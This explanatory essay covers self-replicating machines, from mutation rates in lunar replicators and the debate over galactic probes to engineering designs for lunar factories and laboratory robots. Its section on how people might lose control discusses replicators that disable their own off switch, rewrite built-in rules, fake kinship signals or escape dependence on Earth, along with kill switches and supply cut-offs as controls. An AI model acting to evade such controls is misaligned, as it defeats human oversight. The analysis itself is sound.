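| 50 per cent | 6.6 hours | 20 years | 1,070 years |

Because lunar machines would reproduce slowly, a change that would spread through a flask of bacteria within days could take nearly two centuries to spread among them by blind selection.

The real process could be slower or faster than this. In 179 years the ordinary machines would double 179 times, but a million one-tonne machines would outweigh the Moon after 47 doublings, so growth would have to stop long before the variant caught up. The variant could then spread only as old machines wore out and were replaced, at a pace that would depend on how long machines last. It could catch up sooner because selection acts on whole camps, and there would be fewer camps than machines. With a 10 per cent shorter doubling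 time, a variant that started as one camp in a thousand would need only about 90 years to catch up. It might also never spread, because a landslide could destroy the first improved camp before it had made a copy.

A useful error has to occur in the first place, and here the error rate makes an even bigger difference than the doubling time. In a settled population of a million machines that each last ten years, the workshops would make 100,000 replacements a year. If one error in a thousand is an improvement and the blueprint is a billion bits long, R = 10⁻⁹ would produce about 100 improvements a year, while R = 10⁻¹⁵ would produce one every 10,000 years. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but the factor of a million between the two results does not depend on it.

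Deliberate redesign can spread much faster than natural selection, so the slowness of selection offers no protection against it. If a designer adds a better wheel to the blueprint and every workshop switches to the new file, all new machines have that wheel. With a doubling time of one year, they equal the old ones in number after one year instead of 179. A change to the control software could take effect in existing machines as soon as they received it. Redesigned machines would still need metal, power and time to build.

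### The debate over self-replicating probes

Astronomers have argued about the same quantities for probes that would explore the Galaxy and copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Michael Arbib with the first proposal for such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib immediately raised a difficulty: "What if they start to mutate?"

The physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that humanity is alone in the Galaxy. In Tipler (1981), *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, he reasons that any species able to communicate between stars would soon have a self-replicating machine with roughly human intelligence. The species could send a few of these machines to nearby stars, where they would build copies from asteroids and send those onwards. With the rockets of the time, the probes would cover the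 Galaxy in 300 million years, and with faster ones in about 4 million. Tipler put the initial cost at about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. He expected the probes to multiply quickly at first and more slowly as each region filled up. The Galaxy is billions of years old and there are no probes here, so he concluded that nobody had ever sent any.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that prudent civilisations would refuse to build self-replicating probes. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they feared that a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world, or to breed until they had consumed all the matter in the Galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives their figures as about 10⁴⁷ probes after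 150 generations, or about a million years, which requires the number of probes to slightly more than double each generation. Growth would have to stop well before then, because the Galaxy's mass of roughly 10⁴² kilograms would provide only about a hundredth of a gram per probe. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did.

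Their figures describe growth and would be the same for faithful copies as for mutants. Mutation matters to their argument because it might remove limits the makers had built in. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that everyone would be prudent. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the astronomer and novelist David Brin's principle that alien species will not all behave alike, so one civilisation willing to launch probes would be enough to fill the Galaxy. The absence of probes is also less certain than either side assumed. Freitas argued in 1983 that people had searched too little to rule out any but the most conspicuous and destructive kind.

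According to Wiley, Tipler had already conceded that probes might mutate but thought engineers could design them so that a mutated copy would never work. Wiley adds that a checksum might be enough. This number is computed from a file and almost always changes if the file does. He also compares the probes with human cells. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a "cancerous" probe in the whole Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

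That comparison is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a probe would prevent dangerous errors at least as well as a human cell, whose defences evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A runaway probe could also keep spreading after its makers were gone, whereas a cancer dies with its patient. The argument from checksums is better because a checksum directly reduces the error rate.

Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. This might well deal with copying errors. But a probe that can judge its offspring's design could probably also change it deliberately, and we can't tell from the rate of copying errors whether anyone could then control the probe.

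Mutants might also slow the expansion. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes would turn into predators and live off the others. Wiley replies that predators could rarely catch probes that were always heading outwards at full speed, since the predators too would have to stop to make copies. Ellery adds that predator and prey populations would tend to rise and fall in cycles without dying out. Predation seems easier on the Moon, because the camps would stay in place and a neighbouring camp would be full of refined metal.

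Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that manufacturing errors would ruin the probes before they got far. He explicitly excludes any change to the software. A slightly inaccurate machine tool makes a slightly worse one, which makes a worse one still, even though the blueprint remains correct. This is an exception to the rule that machines inherit only what is in their blueprint. If a lunar workshop uses a worn cutting tool to make its next one, the inaccuracy can pass to later generations.

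Biologists had worried about the same problem in cells, where ribosomes, which build proteins, also build the proteins in new ribosomes. In models from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses; otherwise the error rate stabilizes. Living cells normally stay above the critical level.

In Kowald's own, deliberately simple model of the probes, each generation keeps 95 per cent of the function of the one before, so function after n generations is 0.95ⁿ. The worse a probe works, the longer it takes to copy itself, and once function falls below 10 per cent, after 45 generations, it cannot copy itself at all. With five light years between stars, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and need another 114,000 years for the next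 100.

The model assumes that every generation is worse than the last, so it cannot show that a collapse would happen. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the problem, as cells do. But he argues that they would have no reason to, because extra accuracy needs more equipment and time, and designers with limited lifespans would prefer a probe that reaches the nearest stars quickly. This explanation for an empty Galaxy has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's, since every civilisation would have to make the same choice.

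Ellery answers that error-correcting codes would prevent a cumulative catastrophe, but they don't help if the file is undamaged and the errors come from worn tools. He also argues, more convincingly, that the machines could stay accurate through precise measurement and calibration. If a workshop checks each new tool against a fixed standard, such as a wavelength of light, the wear in the old tool need not carry over to the new one.

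Even without such checks, a lunar programme might finish before the decline became serious. If Ellery's machines lost 5 per cent of their function in each generation, as in Kowald's model, the thirteenth generation would have 51 per cent of the original function. Those machines would take about twice as long to copy themselves as the first generation, but the population would still reach 1.6 million.

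## Engineering studies: designs for a lunar factory that builds itself

Since 1980, engineers have proposed values for lunar factories that can be used in the growth formulas: how much machinery has to land first, how long it takes to double, and how much of each new machine must still come from Earth. The proposed starting masses range from about one tonne to 100 tonnes or more, and the plans differ even more in how much work they leave to people.

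### Why the Moon

The main attraction of a lunar factory that builds itself is that whatever it makes on the Moon doesn't have to be launched from Earth, which is expensive. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), the NASA paper that Clark summarised, takes $10,000 as a typical price for putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit. It estimates that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole means launching about four into orbit. At those rates, a 100-tonne factory would cost $4 billion to launch, not counting the cost of taking it on to the Moon.

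The raw materials are already on the Moon. About 98 per cent of the soil on its dark plains, or maria, is oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminium, magnesium and titanium, according to the averages in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen are scarce in that soil, but Metzger and colleagues point out that ice at the poles contains plenty of all three. No clouds block the sunlight, and solar panels on the best polar peaks might work for 70 per cent of each lunar month.

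Keeping a crew alive on the Moon would be expensive and dangerous, so all the designs rely heavily on robots. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which is short enough for a person on Earth to operate a robot there. Metzger and colleagues suggest that the operator should work in a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, and that the real robot should imitate what happens in the simulation. The asteroid belt is much too far away for remote operation, so robots meant to spread beyond the Moon would need to work unsupervised.

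### NASA's 100-tonne seed

In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered a team at the University of Santa Clara in California to study automation in space. One group studied replicating factories because any lunar factory will eventually exhaust the minerals around it, wear out or become obsolete. Replacing it would require a construction crew unless the factory could build its own successor.

The group described two designs. In one, by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, each factory builds three copies of itself and then switches to making products. If each factory builds all three at once, there are 40 factories after three generations. If it builds them one at a time, there are 326 after nine rounds. Either way, planners would choose the final number in advance.

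The other design, the Lunar Manufacturing Facility, grows outwards from a 100-tonne seed factory. After landing, robots set up a small solar array, choose a site, place radio beacons for navigation and level the ground. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. The robots then assemble a disc-shaped factory on this floor. It is 120 metres across, with a roof of solar cells and the main computer at the centre.

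Mining robots then dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory. A chemical section uses hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil. A fabrication section casts parts from basalt and metal and finishes them with lasers, and an assembly section puts the parts together. The mining robots dump the waste along the inner edge of the pit, and the paving robots cover it, so the factory expands over ground it has already mined.

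The group estimated that all this equipment would total 63 to 146 tonnes and need 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. They settled on 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and partly because some of the equipment, such as the acid plant, could not be made much smaller without a new design.

The seed would make its own mass in one working year. The growth table counts this as two calendar years, presumably because the solar roof works only by day. The group forecasts an output of about a million tonnes a year after ten working years, or 20 calendar years. This assumes that all existing factories cooperate on each new one. N factories together would build the next in 1/N of a working year, so the number of factories would multiply by about 2.7 each working year. If each factory built its copies alone, the number would only double each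 working year, and output after the same period would be 51,200 tonnes a year, about 4 per cent of the forecast.

NASA's group also estimated that describing the seed would take 272 billion bits. About 100 billion of these are for a map of the landing site, which leaves some 170 billion for the factory. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, each copy of the factory's blueprint would contain about 170 errors, far beyond the error threshold if most of the bits mattered. At 10⁻¹⁵, only about one copy in 6,000 would contain any error.

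### How the NASA group thought people might lose control

The group expected engineers to keep changing the factory. New factories did not have to be exact copies, and people on Earth could improve, reorganise or enlarge them by remote control. The lunar computer's role could range from relaying operators' commands to running the whole site. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same factory, list evolution among the abilities engineers might design into a replicating system. They mean that the system would become more complex by adding, removing or changing its own parts.

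The group suggested putting a counter in the factories' stored instructions to end replication after a set number of generations. A signal from Earth could also cut a factory's power. They thought this would be fairly easy because a factory has a central power supply, whereas every cell in an animal produces its own energy. But they thought replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, the range in which some later designs start, might be difficult to stop once there were many of them.

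They then asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. They reached no firm answer, but thought such a machine would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and altering its own hardware. A useful lunar factory would need some of these anyway, since it would have to inspect itself and replace parts to repair itself. The group considered it nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent replicator would behave well, because it might reprogram or rewire any rules its makers had built in.

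Even among machines without such intelligence, selection could cause trouble by favouring those that neglected their other work to reproduce. Machines that happened to repair their relatives and dismantle strangers would also spread. Machines that faked the signs of kinship could then get repairs from unrelated machines and leave even more offspring.

This is a much fuller account of how variation could lead to lost control than the single sentence in Ellery and Eiben. However, the group adapted it from theories of animal behaviour, had little time to spend on the subject, and made no calculations. They also wrote as if individual robots could reproduce, although in their design only the factory as a whole can. The factory also would not multiply for long enough for a faster-growing variant to become common. Over the 20 working years in the growth table, a variant with a 10 per cent shorter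 doubling time would double only about two more times than its neighbours. If it started as one factory in a thousand, it would end as four or five in a thousand.

### Two robots and a furnace

Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, looked for a much smaller seed in a study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts in 2003 and 2004. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the seed sent from Earth would contain two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels, and weigh between 5 and 10 tonnes. Operators on Earth would use it to build a factory covering about a square kilometre, with a refinery, a parts plant, a solar power system and electromagnetic guns. The guns could launch materials into orbit or send newly built factories to distant parts of the Moon.

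The seed in this plan is a tool kit that people use to build a replicator, and it could not replicate without them. Chirikjian saved weight by leaving more of the work to the operators. He also used electromechanical relays and vacuum tubes instead of chips to control the robots, because they are much easier to make from lunar materials, though bulky.

Chirikjian set out to learn whether a factory could copy itself with "no other inputs" than those on the Moon. His final report describes a factory that needs "little input" from elsewhere, an easier goal. He concludes that such a factory appears feasible if engineers can combine existing technologies in new ways, and gives a plan for doing so within 10 to 40 years. His group built some of the pieces, including an actuator made from cast shapes and molten metal, using other materials in place of lunar ones.

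### Six generations of improvement

Metzger and colleagues thought launching a complete replicator would be too expensive, so their plan starts with equipment that cannot copy itself. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Because the first lunar alloys would be poor, the second generation is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. After that, each generation builds a more capable one.

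| Generation | Who runs the machines | What they can make | Where the electronics come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, by teleoperation or from a lunar outpost | Water, gases, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Earth, in finished machines |
| 2 | People, by teleoperation | Also plastics, rubber and some chemicals | Earth, apart from a few crude components |
| 3 | People, with trials of autonomy | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90 per cent local, with chips from Earth |
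| 4 | Robots under close supervision | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95 per cent local |
| 5 | Robots under loose supervision | Robots and ships for the asteroid belt | 99 per cent local, including chips |
| 6 | Robots, almost alone | All the materials they need | Entirely local |

The process takes about 20 years. If the factories work at full speed, it requires 41 tonnes from Earth and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half speed, it requires 12 tonnes and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

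This design comes closest to the scenario in the argument about losing control. Machines build machines, and designers intend each generation to differ from the one before, so the differences accumulate. At first, people on Earth supply the designs and operate the robots. By the sixth generation the robots need almost no supervision, and the industry keeps becoming more sophisticated. Metzger and colleagues also want robots that learn from experience, because people have only ever run factories on Earth. They expect the industry to serve human goals. The danger they discuss is that the first country to build it would keep a permanent lead in industrial power.

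They avoid the term "self-replicator" because no set of machines in the plan makes a complete copy of itself. Different sites would specialise, as they do on Earth, and one laboratory might make the chips for the whole Moon. Blind selection would therefore have little effect. A refinery with a better furnace would not build copies of itself, so the improvement would spread only if a person or an AI decided to use it elsewhere. If there were only one chip laboratory, its owners could also halt growth everywhere, provided they still controlled it.

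The figures come from a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time from one generation to the next. Metzger and colleagues varied the inputs to see which mattered. Commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that rate a generation could take ten years instead of two. They therefore suggest casting many of the parts. Reducing the hours of solar power from 70 to 40 per cent of the month cuts growth more than tenfold. If robotic assembly takes three times as long, the mass launched from Earth rises to about 83 tonnes, unless each generation is allowed more time. The cost estimate leaves out technology development and the operators' wages.

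In 2026, Clark returned to the plan with newer launch prices. SpaceX's Starship rocket can lift 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit and could land on the Moon after refuelling several times. Clark roughly estimates that landing 12 to 41 tonnes would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices, or $100,000 to $125,000 per kilogram. Ellery assumed $2 million per kilogram in 2016.

Clark also thinks that Metzger and colleagues underestimated AI. They expected robots to match a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. Clark thinks AI is already at around monkey level and approaching human level. If Clark is right, an AI could take over much of the design and supervision in the first generation instead of the last.

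### Doubling without copying

In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) suspects that a fully autonomous replicator may need technology from future centuries, and proposes a simpler factory that people guide. The factory counts as having doubled when its mass, power output and production of machines have all doubled, even if nothing in it is a copy. On the Moon, people would run it remotely through tens of thousands of computers on Earth. It would make simple machines and parts, and rockets would deliver the most complicated equipment.

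Shubov expects the factory to reach several million tonnes after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies a starting mass of roughly a thousand tonnes, though he does not specify one. He says that a factory that doubled in less than a year could become a large colony within two decades, and that one that took many years to double would be of little use, but he does not calculate a doubling time for his own design.

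Shubov's most useful figures concern how long industrial machines take to produce their own weight. A 25-tonne steel-pipe mill produces its own weight in two days, and he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole process from raw metal to finished machine. A 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour would need 125 days, running continuously. Shaping metal therefore need not limit the factory's growth rate. But the mill makes only pipe, so a factory of such specialised machines would need many different kinds, and its seed would be heavier.

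The designs also differ on power. Metzger and colleagues expect their first generation of equipment to make solar cells. Shubov doubts that a lunar base could do this, because the cells need semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He would import the cells and cover them with lunar glass.

A guided factory could become enormous without reproducing as organisms do. It would have no offspring to inherit copying errors, and it would stop growing if its operators stopped work or the shipments ended. People could still lose control of it if they handed the operators' job to an AI.

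### Printed motors and vacuum tubes

Ellery has gone furthest in trying to do without supplies from Earth. He starts from the idea that excavators, robot arms, printers and machine tools are all arrangements of motors controlled by electronics. A 3D printer that could make motors and electronics from lunar material could therefore supply the most difficult parts of nearly every other machine. Like Chirikjian, Ellery replaces chips with vacuum tubes, the devices that switched signals in early computers. Tubes need metal, glass and ceramics, but not the extremely pure silicon and microscopic patterns of a chip.

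To achieve closure, Ellery chooses materials that have several uses and come from common rock-forming minerals. The chemical plants would recycle all their reagents. Some materials are still hard to find. A tonne of soil from the maria contains about a third of a gram of tungsten, the usual metal for the hot filament in a tube. Ellery proposes adding material from asteroids, which he says would allow full physical closure.

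Ellery now favours nuclear fission for power, using lunar resources, because a reactor would keep working through the two-week night. But it would require the kind of scarce material and complicated machinery he otherwise tries to avoid. Average soil from the maria contains less than a gram of uranium per tonne, and NASA's group had ruled out a nuclear plant for von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's much larger factory because it would be too heavy and too hard to replicate.

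Vacuum tubes would also severely limit computing. The computers in NASA's seed would need about 15.5 billion bits to operate. At two tubes per bit, as was common in early electronic circuits, that would take 31 billion tubes. A replicator controlled by vacuum tubes would have to be far simpler, or take its instructions from computers elsewhere. It could not run a modern AI to redesign its successors. Left alone, it would change mainly through copying errors, whereas deliberate redesign would drive most changes in the chip-making industry that Metzger and colleagues propose.

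### The last one per cent

Reaching 90 per cent closure is much easier than making up the rest. Freitas and Zachary cite studies that found space factories making other products could reach 90 to 96 per cent. The remainder is what engineers call "vitamin parts", such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Some of the difficulty comes from scarce elements. NASA's group measured this with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of itself. For a single element n, the ratio is

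Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the group took to be 93 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent of a machine is aluminium. Soil from the maria is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a kilogram of machine requires only about 160 grams of soil. If that 1 per cent were copper, it would require about 750 kilograms, because a tonne of the soil contains only 14 grams of copper. The NASA design therefore uses aluminium wire with insulation spun from basalt.

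The scarcest element determines how much soil the factory needs. The NASA seed, which uses 18 elements, reaches full closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms. Either factory could reach 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less. Lubricants are also hard to make, because most oils consist largely of carbon and hydrogen, which are scarce in lunar soil. Extracting a kilogram of carbon would take about ten tonnes of soil from the maria, so a factory far from the polar ice might have to import its oil.

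This calculation covers only the elements, and making the parts is a separate problem. A machine that makes chips has many precise parts, which take other machines to make, and those machines may need parts that nothing in the factory can make. NASA's group showed that the list of parts is finite only if making each part adds, on average, less than one new part to it. If each adds half a part on average, the complete list is twice as long as the original. At 0.9 it is ten times as long, and at 0.99 a hundred times. Nobody knows what the figure would be for a real factory, or how small a self-sufficient one could be.

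Even a small dependence on Earth can limit a factory's growth. Suppose 1 per cent of the mass of every new machine has to come from Earth and rockets deliver ten tonnes a year. The factories can then add at most 1,000 tonnes of machines a year, however many factories there are, so growth becomes linear instead of exponential. To keep growing exponentially, they would need shipments to grow exponentially too. An industry of 40,000 tonnes would need 400 tonnes of imports to double once. After ten doublings, it would need about 400,000 tonnes to double again.

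A factory above the closure threshold can keep growing without shipments from Earth. The threshold doesn't correspond to a particular percentage of mass made on the Moon. A lack of chips alone can keep a factory below it, while a factory that imports a tenth of its mass might keep growing more slowly without those imports if it could replace every imported part with a cruder one of its own.

Below the threshold, people on Earth can stop growth by stopping shipments, without relying on the machines to obey a command. Machines already on the Moon would keep working until their imported parts failed, and a stockpile of parts could delay the effect of stopping shipments. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7-tonne set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues describe, so ten tonnes of electronics stored on the Moon would be enough for about 25 more such sets.

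The larger problem is that the owners would want to end this dependence on Earth. Freitas and Zachary thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent than to process the much larger amount of soil needed to replace it. Metzger and colleagues concluded the opposite for an industry that keeps doubling, because within a few decades even the chips alone would cost too much to launch. Both can be right, since the total cost of imports grows with the industry. The owners would therefore have the strongest reason to stop importing, and so give up a means of controlling the machines from Earth, when the machines were most numerous.

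### Comparing the designs

The designs aim at different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Design | Mass landed to start | Growth | Closure | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 100 tonnes | Doubles in one working year (two calendar years) | Full in principle; 90 to 95 per cent may be cheaper | Redesign and as much supervision as they choose |
| Chirikjian | 5 to 10 tonnes | – | Nearly full | Building the first factory by remote control |
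| Metzger and colleagues | 12 or 41 tonnes over about 20 years | A new generation every two years | Rises to full by the sixth generation | Operating the robots at first, then supervising less and less |
| Shubov | Roughly 1,000 tonnes implied | Ideally doubles in under a year | Partial; complicated machinery comes from Earth | Running the factory from Earth |
| Ellery | 1 tonne, assumed in a cost estimate | Triples in each generation | Full, with asteroid material | As little as possible |

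A lighter seed is not necessarily more advanced. Chirikjian's seed is light because people do most of the thinking, and Metzger and colleagues save mass by spreading the work over several generations. Ellery assumed a mass of one tonne to calculate costs, whereas NASA's group based its figure of 100 tonnes on a list of equipment. But NASA's group called its numbers "only crude estimates", and Metzger and colleagues described their assessment as very rough.

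Nobody has built any of these factories. A paper design can show that the masses and energy flows add up and which parts will be hardest to make, but not whether a digger will survive years of abrasive dust or how often a finished copy will fail to work. The growth figures for NASA's seed assume that every factory works and copies its blueprint without error, so they are no evidence of how such machines would change if left alone.

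NASA's group proposed to find out in four stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would then have to build another, a step the group called the fertility test. Next, the robot would make useful products as well as copies. In the third stage, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make its own parts and the machines that produce them. In the last stage, which the group expected to be the hardest, it would start from soil.

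## Laboratory hardware: robots that have assembled robots

Several laboratories have built machines that carry out the first part of NASA's plan, assembling a copy from finished parts. None of these machines digs, refines metal or makes a motor. People manufacture the parts, which often contain most of what makes the robot work.

The earliest such devices were wooden blocks rather than robots. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose cut them in the 1950s with edges that could hook together. Loose blocks stayed separate when he shook them, but if he added a pair that was already hooked, it tilted its neighbours so that they hooked together too. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* calls assembly from existing parts the simplest form of self-replication. Penrose's blocks could hook together in two ways, and each kind of pair produced more of its own kind,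 but there was no third kind for them to evolve into.

### Copies made from a few finished parts

In 2002 Gregory Chirikjian, who later designed the lunar factory with the light seed, ran a course at Johns Hopkins on robots that copy themselves. Eight groups of students tried to design robots that could build working copies of themselves from a complete set of parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes several of their prototypes, which people steered by remote control.

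Chirikjian's colleague Jackrit Suthakorn then led work on a Lego robot that needed no driver. It followed lines on the floor to four preassembled parts and brought them together, and magnets and shaped blocks held them in place. Each copy took 135 seconds. The only problems *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* mentions in more than 20 trials are slight gripping errors, which happened when someone had put a part down badly. The new robot switched itself on 20 seconds after completion and followed the line back to the start. Both robots were then meant to begin again if somebody laid out more parts.

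*Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* notes that one of the four parts, the controller, already held the same program as the original's. People had therefore done the job of von Neumann's copier, B. The Lego robots could not inherit a copying error, because a flipped bit in the parent's program would not have been passed to the offspring.

The best-known demonstration came from Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues, 2005) describes robots made of identical cubes, each about ten centimetres across and weighing 625 grams. A cut along the cube's long diagonal divides it into two halves, and a motor turns one half against the other, so a stack of cubes can bend over like an arm. Electromagnets on the faces pick up and release other cubes.

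A four-cube tower copied itself in two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The tower bent over and set its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes fetched new ones from "feeding stations", which the experimenters kept filled, and stacked them on the first. A robot cannot reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy helped by bending and standing itself up. According to Cornell's *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the cubes drew power from contacts in the table, and each contained the complete program for replication. As with the Lego robot, the blueprint came with the parts, and the parent had no way to pass on a change.

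Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University called the cubes a "tour de force of elegant engineering", but Chirikjian told Peter Weiss of *Science News* that they were complex things assembled in a trivial way. He thought it would be more impressive to assemble something complex from simple parts. Zykov defended the design in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), arguing that living things also consist of huge numbers of a few standard units, the 20 amino acids. The comparison helps explain why identical modules make copying easier. But an amino acid is a small molecule, whereas each cube has a motor and a computer, and four cubes make a whole robot.

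In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) describe a robot that assembled six parts into an exact working copy of itself, in surroundings they had only partly arranged for it. They built the robot from simple parts instead of a few complex modules, and they suggest that a fully autonomous machine might one day copy itself from many very basic components. Six parts is still few compared with the thousands in an ordinary car, and a lunar robot would also have to make its parts from soil before assembling them.

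### Measuring how much the machine does

Von Neumann's warning about parts that are too large applies to all these robots, but some do more of the work of copying themselves than others. Researchers have therefore tried to measure degrees of self-replication, and they disagree about what to measure.

Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, treat self-replication as a relation between a system and its surroundings. They compare two futures that are as alike as possible, except that the system is present at the start of one and absent from the other. If P₁ is the total amount of the system, and of things sufficiently like it, that exists over time in the first future, and P₀ is the total in the second, then its self-replicability is

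log(P₁ / P₀).

Suppose that technicians building robots by hand would have an average of ten in their workshop over the years, and that giving them one robot to help would raise the average to 20. The robot's self-replicability in that workshop is the natural logarithm of 20/10, or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that the robot made no difference, and a negative score that it lowered the average. The score depends on the robot's surroundings. Adams and Lipson expect a Lego robot from Chirikjian's laboratory to score high where there is a track with parts beside it, and about zero anywhere else.

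By design, this measure leaves out how the copying works and who controls it, so it is less useful for the lunar argument. It is also infinite for any system that could not appear unless one already existed. Nobody expects robots to form spontaneously from spare cubes or lunar soil, so a toy and a lunar factory could both have infinite scores.

The measure from Chirikjian's group looks inside the machine. Lee and Chirikjian gauge the complexity of each part by counting its active elements, and they also count the connections between parts. Jones and Straub (2017), in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, give a later version of the formula for the degree of self-replication:

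D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave).

C_min and C_max are the complexities of the simplest and most complex parts, C_total is the sum of all the parts' complexities, and C_ave is their average. The second factor is therefore the number of parts. A robot scores highly if it assembles many simple parts of about equal complexity.

If a robot with 100 active elements arrives as two halves with 50 elements each, D is 1 × 2 × 1/50, or 0.04. If the same robot arrives as 100 parts with one element each, D is 100, which is 2,500 times as high. If it arrives as nine parts with one element each and a computer with 91, D is about 0.011, lower than for the two halves, because one part is far more complex than the others. A lunar camp that made everything except its chips would score low for the same reason, even if the chips were a tiny fraction of its mass.

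D describes how difficult the task is, not how reliably a robot performs it. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of ending up in the right place, a robot made of two parts works 98 per cent of the time and one made of 100 parts only 37 per cent. Counting elements can also miss what assembly achieves. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) gives the example of gears, which together form a transmission that does something no number of loose gears can do.

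The two groups also disagree about outside help. Lee and Chirikjian call a system "replicating", but not "self-replicating", if an external agent controls any of the process. Adams and Lipson take this to mean that the Cornell cubes would not be self-replicating if a person kept refilling the feeding stations, but would be if there were an endless supply at the same spot. They see no difference between the two cases. The difference is large for someone who wants to stop the robots, because a person can stop refilling the stations.

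### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, is the only machine in this section that makes any of its own parts. It melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers to make brackets, gears and other pieces for another printer. People buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, estimated that RepRap was about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it made about half its parts and making parts was about half the job. The other half is assembly, which the Cornell cubes do themselves.

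RepRap has had far more generations than any of the robots. In 2008, soon after people assembled the first complete copy, it printed a part for a third printer. Owners have since printed parts for one another's machines. Jones and Straub note that many consumer printers descend from the design.

It is also the clearest case of inherited change. The blueprint is a set of computer files that anyone can edit. If an owner designs a stiffer bracket and shares the file, later printers can have the new bracket and print it for their own successors. Early models gave way to quite different ones this way. People made all these changes deliberately and chose which versions to build. A printer with a crooked frame might print crooked parts, as in Kowald's worry about worn tools, but whoever assembles the next printer can straighten it.

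### Blocks that could become a building or a robot

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a kit designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which robots and structures are made from the same building blocks. The basic block is an open frame made of circuit boards, ten centimetres across and weighing 65 grams. It carries power and data as well as loads. Other pieces contain a battery and computer, a motorised joint or a gripper. Together they make a robot that moves like an inchworm over a lattice of blocks and carries new blocks into place.

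To copy itself, the robot would anchor a gripper and a control block to the lattice and build outwards. It could not assemble the copy lying flat, because the magnets would hold the copy down. The gripper can pick up only three kinds of piece, so the robot would have to attach any other piece to one of these before placing it. The group built the pieces and an assembler robot but demonstrated the copying only in simulation. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes the copying as something the robots do, which goes further than the 2022 results.

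The simulations do show why a builder might want robots to multiply. Doubling the side of a large cube makes the job take one small robot about 16 times as long, because it must carry eight times as many blocks about twice as far. If the number of robots also doubles, the job takes about eight times as long. If the robots also build larger robots that carry many blocks at once, it takes only about four times as long.

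A central computer chooses how many robots to make, and what sizes, before construction begins. It searches a tree of options in which each robot can "build", "reproduce" or "evolve", where "evolve" means building a bigger robot from a design that people have supplied. The robots receive one task at a time. Such a system might produce many robots without any of them inheriting anything, and whoever ran the central computer would set the limit on their number.

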